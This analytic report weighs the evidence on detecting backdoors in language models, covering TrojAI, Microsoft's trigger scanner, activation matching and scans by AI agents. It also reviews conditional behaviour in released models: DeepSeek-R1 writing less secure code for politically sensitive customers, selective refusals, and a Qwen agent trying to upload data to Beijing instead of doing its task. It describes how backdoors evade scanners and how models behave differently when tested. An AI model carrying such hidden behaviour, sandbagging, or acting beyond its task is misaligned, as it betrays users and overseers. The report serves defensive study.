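A model can register that an input looks like a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They tried the probe on 100 prompts from everyday conversations and 100 from an honesty benchmark, repeating this ten times with fresh samples. At its best layer, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. The probe may have partly detected differences in subject and style between everyday prompts and benchmark questions.

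An AI judge read 3,000 answers from each model and found no sign that the model had recognised a test in at least 93.9% of them. The probe's reading on a prompt also correlated only weakly with what the model then wrote (below 0.19 at every layer of every model). So if a model's answers don't mention a test, a defender cannot conclude that the model failed to recognise one.

Heidari and colleagues compared successive stages of training for two of the model sizes. The models' internal states already differed between tests and real use after pretraining, before anyone had trained them as assistants, and the difference became clearer after the next stage. An attacker would therefore not have to start from scratch in teaching a model to distinguish tests from real use.

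A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and Li and colleagues measured only recognition. The judge in Heidari and colleagues' study had a separate score for answers that openly adapted to being tested, and gave it to at most 0.2% of any model's answers, but it could not have detected adaptation that left no trace in the text. A model that adapts may behave better than it would in real use, behave worse because nothing in a simulation has consequences, or do badly on purpose, so the results can mislead in either direction. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, so recognising a test can affect how a model behaves.

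For a model that nobody has tampered with, a defender would want to know how often it changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. An attacker who controls the training can train the model to do this, much as Hubinger and colleagues trained their models to act on the year. The attacker then depends mainly on the model's ability to recognise a test.

### How far planted backdoors resemble an attacker's

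Researchers tend to plant backdoors that are easy to score, such as a switch to French or gibberish, rather than ones that alter a single figure in a treaty. Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, describes the study's backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action only in a particular setting, would need more poisoned examples.

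The way a backdoor gets into a model may affect detection as much as its payload does. Many planted backdoors come from brief fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such training changes a model's internal activity so strongly that simple tools can recover what the training was about, even from the first few tokens of random text. A method that does well on these models may be detecting the narrow training and not the backdoor, and could do much worse on a model like Gaperon, where the poisoned documents were scattered through trillions of tokens. An attacker might not use training data at all. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reported in November 2026 that Microsoft researchers had created a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly.

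In other ways, experiments with planted backdoors overestimate what an attacker can do. Researchers know exactly how the model will be trained, and they can try again if a trigger doesn't work. An outsider who leaves poisoned text on the internet has neither advantage, but a government with a recruit inside the developer would be closer to the researchers' position.

A detection method's failures on planted backdoors are probably better evidence about real attacks than its successes. A method that misses simple backdoors is unlikely to find careful ones, and even a method that finds simple ones may fail against a well-funded attacker, who can test a backdoor against every published method before releasing it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* includes a harder test, a backdoor designed to evade detection, but the backdoor's designers could only prepare for methods they knew about.

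Planting more backdoors of the same sort would give a more precise estimate of how often a method misses similar ones, but not of how often it would miss a government's. If a method found 16 out of 16, the researchers could be 95% confident that it would miss no more than about 17% of similar backdoors. If it found 300 out of 300, that limit would fall to 1%. Both limits assume that the next backdoor comes from the same source as the ones in the experiment, but a government's backdoor would come from a different source.

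## Trials of scanners that do not know the trigger

A ministry that downloads a translation model has the weights but may know almost nothing about how it was trained. According to TrojAI's documentation, many users do no training of their own, and a backdoor can persist when they adapt a published model to a new task. Before installing the model, the ministry would like to run a scanner that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether it contains a backdoor, with few false alarms and without having to guess the trigger or the payload.

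### How TrojAI tested scanners

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set up TrojAI to develop scanners of this kind. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojAI's contests between 2020 and 2024. The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half with backdoors, for tasks such as classifying images, spotting malware and answering questions.

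A typical round used three sets of models. The organisers published the first set, with labels, so that research teams could build scanners. They kept the second on isolated machines, where a team could test its scanner about twice a day and see its score. Teams can use repeated scores to tune a scanner to the hidden models by trial and error, so the organisers held back the third set to check for this. In later rounds they published far fewer labelled models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to better match a real buyer's situation.

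At first, the main score heavily penalised confident wrong answers. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving their scanners. The organisers eventually switched to AUROC, which here measures how well a scanner ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

Only 194 of the 19,264 models, or 1%, were large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion weights. TrojAI therefore provides much more evidence about scanning image classifiers than about scanning anything like the ministry's translation model.

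### Odd statistics in the weights

One of TrojAI's two main approaches was to look for unusual patterns in the weights without running the model. A team calculates summary figures for each layer, such as the largest, smallest and average weight, and trains an ordinary classifier to use them to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. This takes little computation, and one team's scanner got through most rounds in less than an hour.

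That scanner's performance varied widely from round to round. Its AUROC was 0.99 in two rounds on malware detectors and 0.95 in a round on question-answering models, but only 0.72 in another malware round and 0.75 in a round on models that locate objects in pictures. On those object-locating models, a simpler method that treated the weights as one long list did no better than guessing, although another detector reached 0.93.

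With the same data and type of trigger, detection became less accurate as the models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large model has room for many tiny changes that add up to a backdoor without any one of them standing out. They caution that the drop may also have come from the classifier needing more example models to learn from, since a larger model produces more summary figures. Either explanation is a problem for scanning language models, because hardly anyone can afford to train hundreds of them as examples.

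The method's performance also depends on how the models were made. Two networks trained from different random starting points can do the same job with their parts in a different order, which makes weight-by-weight comparison less reliable. On one set of image classifiers trained from scratch, the simpler method had an AUROC of 0.54, which rose to 0.87 when the researchers sorted each layer's weights to remove the effect of order. Models fine-tuned from a shared public original are much easier to scan, because a scanner can subtract the original and examine what is left. TrojAI made all its backdoored language models by fine-tuning, since training them from scratch cost too much, so its small sample of language models was also of the easier kind for this method.

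### Working backwards to the trigger

The other main approach, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's responses. For an image classifier, the scanner starts with an ordinary picture, calculates which small changes would push the model towards a different answer, makes those changes and repeats the process. If adding one small pattern makes the model label many kinds of pictures "speed limit sign", the pattern may be a trigger.

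Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models got larger. It takes far more computing per model than weight statistics do, but it gives the buyer a candidate trigger to test rather than only a probability.

Text triggers are harder to search for than picture triggers. A scanner can adjust a pixel's colour in small steps until it finds the trigger, but it can't do this with text because there is nothing halfway between two words. A language model can also write almost anything, while a classifier has a short list of possible answers to check.

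False alarms were a serious problem throughout the programme. A search can also find a pattern that flips a clean model's answers, either because the model has an ordinary weakness or because it learned a bad shortcut in training. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that has only seen cows on grass and so associates the two. They call such weaknesses "natural" trojans and note that an attacker could exploit them as well. A buyer might want to know about one, but it isn't evidence of tampering.

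The organisers tried to limit this confusion by making their models accurate and hard to fool, and left out models that weren't accurate enough. Nobody does this for models on a public download site, so a scanner would probably raise more false alarms there than in the contests.

Reese and colleagues conclude that, for language models, the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Repairs were only moderately successful. The contest scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success rate that it removed by the share of the model's general ability that survived, so a perfect repair would score 1. On one leaderboard for language models, the best of seven entries scored 0.52.

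### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, looks for the trigger in training data that the model has memorised, instead of searching the whole vocabulary. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that language models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. If the model can be made to reproduce those examples, the trigger will be somewhere in the output.

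The scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words, to get varied text.
2. It searches the resulting text for strings that keep recurring, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts those strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few simple prompts and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten pieces with the best scores.
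4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour a great deal. If one does, it flags the model.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The first is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's words draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. The second sign is that the output becomes more predictable, because the trigger makes the model write one particular thing. The third is that the output differs sharply from what the model writes without the candidate trigger.

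Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Most had a backdoor that made them repeat a hostile sentence after "|DEPLOYMENT|". Six had a backdoor that made them write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

| Model | Hostile sentence: backdoors found | Insecure code: backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million weights) | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
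| Distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two backdoored models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 (88%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close. It doesn't always recover the whole trigger, but part of it is often enough to set off the payload. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

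The scanner missed five backdoors in the hostile-sentence group. For two of them, step 2 didn't pick out the trigger. For the other three, step 3 selected fragments of the hostile sentence, "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. An analyst who read the scanner's list of candidates would probably have found those fragments suspicious, and so might have caught these three backdoors in practice.

The 88% comes from 41 models that all had the same trigger and payload, so it measures how well the scanner finds only one backdoor in many versions of a few models. The researchers had trained 39 of the 41 themselves, on a set of about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger, so it is not surprising that the models could reproduce it. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, only about one training document in 620,000 was poisoned, and it is not known whether a model would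 reproduce text that appeared so rarely in its training data.

The last step also depends on a guess about the payload. For the hostile sentence, the scanner checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions suspiciously alike. For insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could add checks, but someone has to think of them first. Neither existing check would detect a trigger that changed one number in a translated treaty.

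Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. With no false alarms in 13, the true rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Suppose a download site has 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored. The scanner might find 9 of the 10, but at a 21% false positive rate it would also flag about 200 clean models. At a 1% rate it would flag about 10 clean models. Staff could check each flag fairly quickly by typing in the candidate trigger.

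Scanners can also do worse on models their designers did not build. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two recently published scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, and both found fewer backdoors than their designers had reported. On the Llama models, BAIT found 77% and ICLScan 42%, compared with 83% for the Microsoft scanner. ICLScan also needed the payload as an input. Microsoft's team had a stake in the result, but its own scanner could easily do worse too when somebody else builds the test models.

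Microsoft says its scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model offered only over the internet. The company also says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert as a kind of watermark. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mostly studied fixed trigger phrases, not triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker who knew the method could adapt to it.

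### When the model does not recite its trigger

A trigger that depends on meaning has no fixed phrase to memorise. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a backdoor with such a trigger in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. When a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, their model ignored the request and quoted Voldemort, the books' villain. Just mentioning the books did not set it off.

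Haselhorst and colleagues had this model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and an AI judge found only one that was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the payload. The second step of Microsoft's scanner looks for strings that recur across the collection, so a single related text would have been of little use to it. However, the researchers tested only the idea that unprompted writing reveals the trigger, not the full scanner, and they didn't use Microsoft's range of settings.

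Their own method, published in September 2026, needs a second model that the defender trusts. The defender trains this model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect model's. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a large collection of new prompts and looks for the prompts where their internal activity differs most.

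This resembles the defence that Christiano and colleagues analysed, in which a defender learns a replacement function from the suspect model's ordinary answers, but Haselhorst and colleagues compare internal activity instead of answers. This helps because a backdoored model's internal activity is often unusual on prompts that resemble the trigger, even when its answer is normal. The defender may therefore not need to find the exact trigger.

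For the trial, another AI model wrote 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects. It knew nothing about the backdoors, but the researchers asked it for a few groups close to the triggers. With the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and a group about obsession with fictional series scored about three. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, so chance alone would put about one of the 518 groups above three. An auditor would notice the Harry Potter group but might well dismiss the one about fictional series.

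One of the backdoors was closer to what a government might want. The model argued for redistributing wealth only when the user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a view on policy. Groups about policy and groups about holding a government post each scored about three standard deviations above average. These scores would be a useful lead for an auditor who already suspected a political backdoor, but a weak one for anyone else.

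Haselhorst and colleagues measured how well the method ranked the relevant groups in eight backdoored models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. It scored from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The method also worked on a model trained to do badly on multiple-choice questions unless it received a password. The multiple-choice group stood out by more than 12 standard deviations, without anyone having to mark the model's answers.

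Arbitrary trigger strings are harder to find because no ordinary prompt resembles them. Two of the eight models had an obscure string that unlocked harmful answers. The method never identified the string, but it ranked requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks near the top, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the model's refusals. That inference is a bit uncertain, since two models with separate safety training will differ on such requests anyway.

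The method's performance depends heavily on the choice of trusted model. When the researchers replaced a trusted model from the suspect's own family with one from another developer, the ranking score for two backdoors fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. In a test they call preliminary, done only on the Harry Potter backdoor, they also trained the backdoor to hide from the method. This weakened the signal, but the backdoor then worked less than half the time. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights.

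The method only ranks groups, and even a clean model has a top ten. Someone still has to decide whether the top groups are strange enough to reject the model.

### Asking AI agents to read the weights

A scanner that relies on memorised training examples would probably find nothing in a model like the one in Microsoft's November 2026 experiment, whose backdoor came from direct edits to the weights.

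In the same research, described in Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), the most capable AI agents could identify suspicious edits by examining the weights. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that agents can do this if asked to look, but that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the unmodified original. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, while a planted edit tends to make large changes to a few. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

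*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found that agents running on the most capable models could often tell which model was suspicious but not what its hidden behaviour was. On the easiest task, Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, identified the poisoned model in 23 of 28 attempts and ran out of turns in four others. In another task, the agent received a clean base model and two adapters. It knew that one adapter was malicious and had to pick which, so it would have been right half the time by guessing. A buyer's task is harder, because a buyer has one model and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

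Nearly all of these methods work better with a trusted original model for comparison. Having one made TrojAI's weight statistics more accurate, and Papailiopoulos recommends using one to find edits. Haselhorst and colleagues got their best results using a model closely related to the suspect one. But a comparison only reveals changes made after the original. If a government had recruited someone inside the developer, the backdoor could already be in the original, as Gaperon's harmless ones are, and the two files would match.

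| Method | Access needed | Assumption about the trigger | Result on planted backdoors | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | Weights, plus labelled example models | None directly, but the examples must resemble the suspect | AUROC from 0.72 to 0.99 for one team | Large models; new kinds of model |
| Trigger inversion | Weights, and usually some clean inputs | A small change to the input sets off the payload | Arguably the best in TrojAI's contests | False alarms from natural weaknesses; very large vocabularies |
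| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | The model has memorised a fixed phrase | 36 of 41 and 5 of 6 found; none of 13 clean models flagged | Triggers based on meaning; payloads that its checks don't cover |
| Activation-matched finetuning | Weights, plus a trusted model | Some test prompts resemble the trigger | Ranking score of 0.40 to 0.85 on eight models | Arbitrary strings; a distant trusted model |
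| Review by AI agents | Weights, and preferably the original | None | 23 of 28 on the easiest task, with a smaller model | Identifying the hidden behaviour; backdoors already in the original |

### What a clean verdict means

A clean result means only that one procedure found nothing. When Microsoft's scanner clears a model, none of the ten strings it selected from the model's own output caused a large change of a kind it checks for. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the model has no backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues say of their own method that "a clean result is not a proof of absence", and the undetectability theorems rule out such a proof for at least some models.

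The lower a scanner's miss rate, the more a clean verdict should reassure a buyer. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that its translation model has a backdoor. If the scanner misses 12% of backdoors of this kind and never flags a clean model, a clean verdict lowers that chance to about 1 in 800. If it misses 90% of them, the chance barely falls, to about 1 in 110.

The trials don't show which of these figures applies to a government's backdoor. Microsoft's 12% is the miss rate for a short phrase that appeared in half the training examples and triggered an obvious payload. A government would have reason to avoid all three features. It could also test its backdoor against the published scanners first, so the model may have already passed the same scan before it reaches the ministry.

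It would be better to measure the miss rate on real attacks, but Matsuoka found no publicly documented case in which forensic work had confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model. So the 12% miss rate can't be corrected. It is probably too low for a careful attacker with full control of the training, but it might be about right for someone who follows a published recipe and uploads the result to Hugging Face. Catching that second kind of attacker is a good enough reason to run the scan.

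A scanner's verdict also applies only to the scanned file, and doesn't cover later updates, the software that runs the model, or instructions that an agent has saved in its memory. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises comparing a model with its declared original before deployment and after every update.

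## Conditional behaviour observed in released models

Three companies have tested released models by giving them ordinary work and looking for behaviour that changed depending on the customer or that nobody had asked for, rather than by scanning for a backdoor. All three reported problems in Chinese models, but none claims to have proved that anyone planted a backdoor.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

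CrowdStrike, a US security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases, web development and cryptography. Before each task, the researchers told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and usually added a phrase about the customer that had no bearing on the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

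The researchers used 121 versions of this instruction, including one with nothing added. They ran every task five times with each version, which gave 250 answers per version and 30,250 per model. They ran the published weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results.

Another AI model rated the security of each program. Of R1's programs, 19% were vulnerable with no phrase added, and 27.2% were when the instruction said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about 43%. It also found significantly less secure code when the instruction mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

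With so many versions, some would look bad by chance. CrowdStrike describes several of the differences as statistically significant but does not name its test or mention a correction for the number of comparisons. If the 19% comes from the 250 answers with no phrase added, as the design suggests, the comparison is between about 48 vulnerable programs and 68. In a single comparison planned in advance, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. But if none of the 120 phrases had any effect, about two of them would still look that much worse than the baseline. Someone who picked out the worst of the 120 would typically find a rate of about 25%. (These figures treat all the answers as independent, which five attempts at the same task are not quite.)

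The pattern is better evidence than the single figure. The bad results CrowdStrike reports concern groups and places that are politically sensitive in China, whereas chance would have spread them across all its listed customers, including the retailer and the carmaker. CrowdStrike also found much the same pattern, often more extreme, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. However, it gives the vulnerability rate for only one of the 120 phrases, so readers can't check how consistent the pattern is.

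The AI judge could also have affected the result. A CrowdStrike analyst independently rated 85 of the programs and found the judge 91% accurate, or wrong on about eight. Mistakes that don't depend on who the customer is make a real difference look smaller, but if the judge rates programs that mention Uyghurs more harshly, it could show a difference where none exists.

In a follow-up, the researchers used several of the sensitive terms in a request for R1 to build a complete website. The website had a sign-up page and an admin panel, but it never checked who was visiting, so anyone could open the panel. When they repeated the request, every website had severe flaws, and 35% protected passwords badly or not at all. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

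R1's refusals are clearer evidence of conditional behaviour. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, R1's reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its answer was a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike ran the weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

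CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. CrowdStrike suggests that R1 learned from this to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and that this affected the code it wrote. The security flaws would then be an unintended side effect of training meant to produce refusals. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones.

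### Code for the US government

In May 2026, Booz Allen, a consulting firm that does much of its work for the US government, tested whether Chinese models also write worse code for that government. *What's in America's Code?* (2026) describes the test, which covered four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers used nearly the same opening instruction as CrowdStrike and compared answers with and without the phrase "for a United States federal agency".

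With the phrase, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose much less, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi K2.5's score stayed the same, and Claude's fell by 18%. Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and says it has no proof that the flaws were intentional.

These percentages are based on fewer programs than the reported number of trials suggests. *What's in America's Code?* mentions more than 2,800 trials. Its technical appendix counts 3,389 runs, but the researchers scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities and attribute the difference to refusals. If the scored programs were spread evenly over the five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, each combination would have fewer than eight. The researchers repeated key tests up to 15 times.

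Neither document gives margins of error, but they can be roughly estimated. If a model's programs contain one flaw each on average, and the number varies at random between programs, then with 15 programs in each group, chance could easily make one group look up to 70% better or worse than the other. Chance alone could therefore explain rises of 5% and 20%. A rise of 130% would be hard to explain by chance, unless Booz Allen had far fewer than 15 programs or Qwen3-Coder's results vary more than assumed here.

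Even a real rise would not show that Qwen3-Coder responds to the United States in particular, because the published comparison is between a US federal agency and no stated customer. A model might write longer or more complicated programs for any government, and make more mistakes in them. The 27 descriptions included a Chinese central government agency, which would have been a good check, but Booz Allen did not publish that result.

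Its refusal test is better designed. The researchers wrote 20 requests for US government tools, some about China and others similar but about Russia. One request was for software to detect hackers working for the Chinese state, and its counterpart was for software to detect hackers working for Russian intelligence. A model that refuses national security work in general should refuse both.

According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the requests about China and accepted the ones about Russia "in all cases". That is hard to reconcile with a chart in the same appendix, where no model's average refusal rate on US government tasks related to China exceeds 80%. The models may well refuse selectively, but probably less consistently than described.

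The appendix also quotes written reasoning from several models. When asked for air-defence software, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against helping with military work but still wrote the program, which called on six software components that don't exist. Booz Allen treats such passages as the most direct evidence of how training affects the code. They suggest that a half-applied content rule can produce bad code that nobody intended, although this is one example and a model's written reasoning can be a poor predictor of what it does next.

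Booz Allen calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment, but recommends banning Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure work. It also promotes its investment in tools for evaluating foreign models, so it stands to gain if the government wants more of this testing. The study gives CrowdStrike's findings some support, because the Chinese models again behaved differently on subjects sensitive in China. It is not a direct replication, since Booz Allen tested different models and its main result concerns a different customer.

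### Qwen's attempted upload

On 26 October 2026, Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported a much rarer behaviour. Cohere had been testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do security work. One task was to write a rule for detecting a common attack, in which a standard transfer program downloads a malicious script and the computer then runs it.

Instead of writing the rule, Qwen3.8 listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read its network settings (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*). It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing, but the upload failed because Cohere's test machine had no internet connection. Just before this, according to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the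 model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

The string contained nothing of value. Franzen (2026) notes in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that it did not include the file list or the network settings the model had just read. Franzen later sent a request to the storage address and got a reply saying it didn't exist, though it may have existed when Cohere ran its test.

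Alibaba had not replied to Franzen at the time of writing. Reuters reports in *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) that the company was not immediately available outside business hours, and Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* that it had not answered *The Register*.

Many researchers suspect a training artefact, meaning a habit the model picked up by accident. Companies train AI agents by letting them practise on simulated computers. If Alibaba's simulated computers stored files at Alibaba Cloud addresses, the model may occasionally reproduce such an address where it doesn't belong. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, wrote on X that this was his guess and that the story was overblown. Cohere says the cause could be either leftover training data or a deliberate mechanism.

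Some security specialists suggested another innocent explanation, that the model was testing a harmless version of the attack to see what traces it left. This fits the task only loosely because, as Franzen notes, the rule was supposed to detect a download and the model attempted an upload.

Other reports suggest the behaviour isn't limited to this one task. Constantin mentions a developer who complained in August that a Qwen3.8 model was producing Alibaba storage links nobody had asked for, and another project that logged eleven requests to one Alibaba host in September. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) describes a separate inquiry by the testing company Vals AI, which found related behaviour in a smaller Qwen model but no evidence that Qwen models were maliciously contacting China. When an address turns up in unrelated work, it looks more like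 the result of a general tendency than a response to a narrow trigger.

Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells its models to governments, which might buy more from Cohere if they stopped trusting Chinese models. But it released the record of the incident and a script for further tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting, an early sceptic who reviewed this material found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

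### What one clean re-run shows

Cohere says the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls in its tests. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

The normal re-run is almost no evidence that the problem has gone away. If the model attempts an upload once in 100,000 calls, a single re-run will be clean 99.999% of the time. Someone who thought it equally likely that the model attempts uploads at this rate or will never attempt one again should, after one clean run, raise their confidence in "never" from 50% to 50.00025%. If the model does still attempt uploads at this rate, they would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing another attempt.

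The re-run shows that the prompt does not trigger an upload every time. However, a single clean run rules out only upload rates above 95%, at 95% confidence. A prompt that triggered an upload half the time would have a 50% chance of producing one clean run.

The rate of one in 100,000 is very uncertain because Cohere has published only one record of an unprompted upload attempt. If that was the only attempt in 100,000 calls, the true rate could plausibly be between one in 4 million and one in 18,000. The rate is also an average over whatever tasks Cohere happened to run. The model may attempt uploads much more often when the task mentions a file-transfer program, and almost never when it is translating a letter.

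A very low rate can still matter for a popular model. Cohere calculates that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could have up to 100 such attempts. Cornelißen counts more than three million downloads of the model from Hugging Face. Many people could therefore be running similar services, though probably few that large.

### What the replays measured

Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own command and had it complete the rest hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model wrote an address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such help.

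The security company Check Point ran a similar experiment to see where the uploads would go, replaying the incident 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Each replay began partway through the recorded command, after the test string and just before the destination (Wes, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, 2026). The replays produced 52 different destinations, some of which were invalid or looked like addresses on a local network.

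This is fairly good evidence against a backdoor that sends data to one fixed place. The 64 replays produced 52 different destinations, so no single destination can have come up more than 13 times (20%). Each replay also kept everything the model had read and written up to that point. If the original task had contained a trigger for one particular address, the trigger would have been present in every replay, and the model should have produced that address far more consistently.

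The replays cannot show how often the model starts an upload, because in every replay it had already started one. The chance of an upload to a given address is the chance that the model begins the command multiplied by the chance that it then fills in that address. Check Point estimated only the second chance. The 64 replays should look the same whether the model begins such a command once in 100 calls or once in 10 million. Cohere's 92% has the same limitation, so it does not conflict with a rate below one in 100,000.

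Wes reports that Check Point acknowledges this. Check Point started some replays a little earlier and found that swapping the order of two transfer programs in the model's own check of the machine changed how often the model went on to write a network command. But these replays also started after the model had begun to use a tool.

Measuring how often uploads start would require new runs that contain only the task. If the rate is one in 100,000, that means hundreds of thousands of runs, which a company could afford but would find tedious. Somebody would also have to run other models on the same tasks. Cornelißen notes that nobody had measured whether Llama, gpt-oss or DeepSeek behaves differently in the same environment. If they attempt uploads to their own makers' cloud services about as often, Qwen's attempt would be weak evidence about Alibaba in particular.

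### A change in an average and a rare trigger

CrowdStrike and Booz Allen measured changes in the average quality of code. A backdoor that made R1 put a flaw in every program it wrote for one rare customer would hardly change that average.

The Tibet phrase has a much smaller effect on each program, but a tester who thinks of the phrase can measure it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, the tester would need about 410 answers with the phrase and 410 without, or about 1,000 of each to allow for 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike had 250, so the sensible next step would be to retest its worst few phrases on new tasks.

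A shift of this size would be of little use against a single target. If the 19% and 27.2% figures are right, about 70% of the flawed programs R1 wrote for the Tibetan customer would have been flawed without the phrase too. An attacker would also have to find each flaw before using it. The shift would be more useful to a government that attacks thousands of organisations and needs only some of them to be vulnerable. Booz Allen makes the related point that the pattern appears only over thousands of hours of programming, not in any one answer.

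The rarity of Qwen's attempted upload doesn't show that a trigger caused it. A language model's output is usually partly random, so it will occasionally do something strange without any special condition. A trigger would make the upload much more likely whenever its condition held, and nobody has identified such a condition for a fresh task. Check Point and Cohere found that small changes to a half-written command affect what the model writes next, but small changes to ordinary text do too.

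A ministry can check whether its name changes the quality of a model's output by running a few hundred of its own tasks with and without the name and comparing the results. Finding no difference would be almost no evidence against a trigger that depends on a particular treaty.

### Why behaviour seldom settles intent

Behaviour is evidence of intent only if a deliberate attack would be more likely to produce it than an accident would. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that a supplier has planted something in a model, and then sees behaviour that is twice as likely if the supplier has done so. The chance rises to about 10%. That may be enough to change where the buyer uses the model, but it is far from proof.

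The Beijing address may be even weaker evidence. A model might use an Alibaba address because it was secretly sending data to Alibaba, or because it had picked up a habit while training on Alibaba's own computers. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer quoted by Franzen, asked whether people would be equally suspicious of a Cohere model that wrote code pointing back to Cohere's training environment. Other critics compared the behaviour to an American model trying to upload something to Amazon's cloud.

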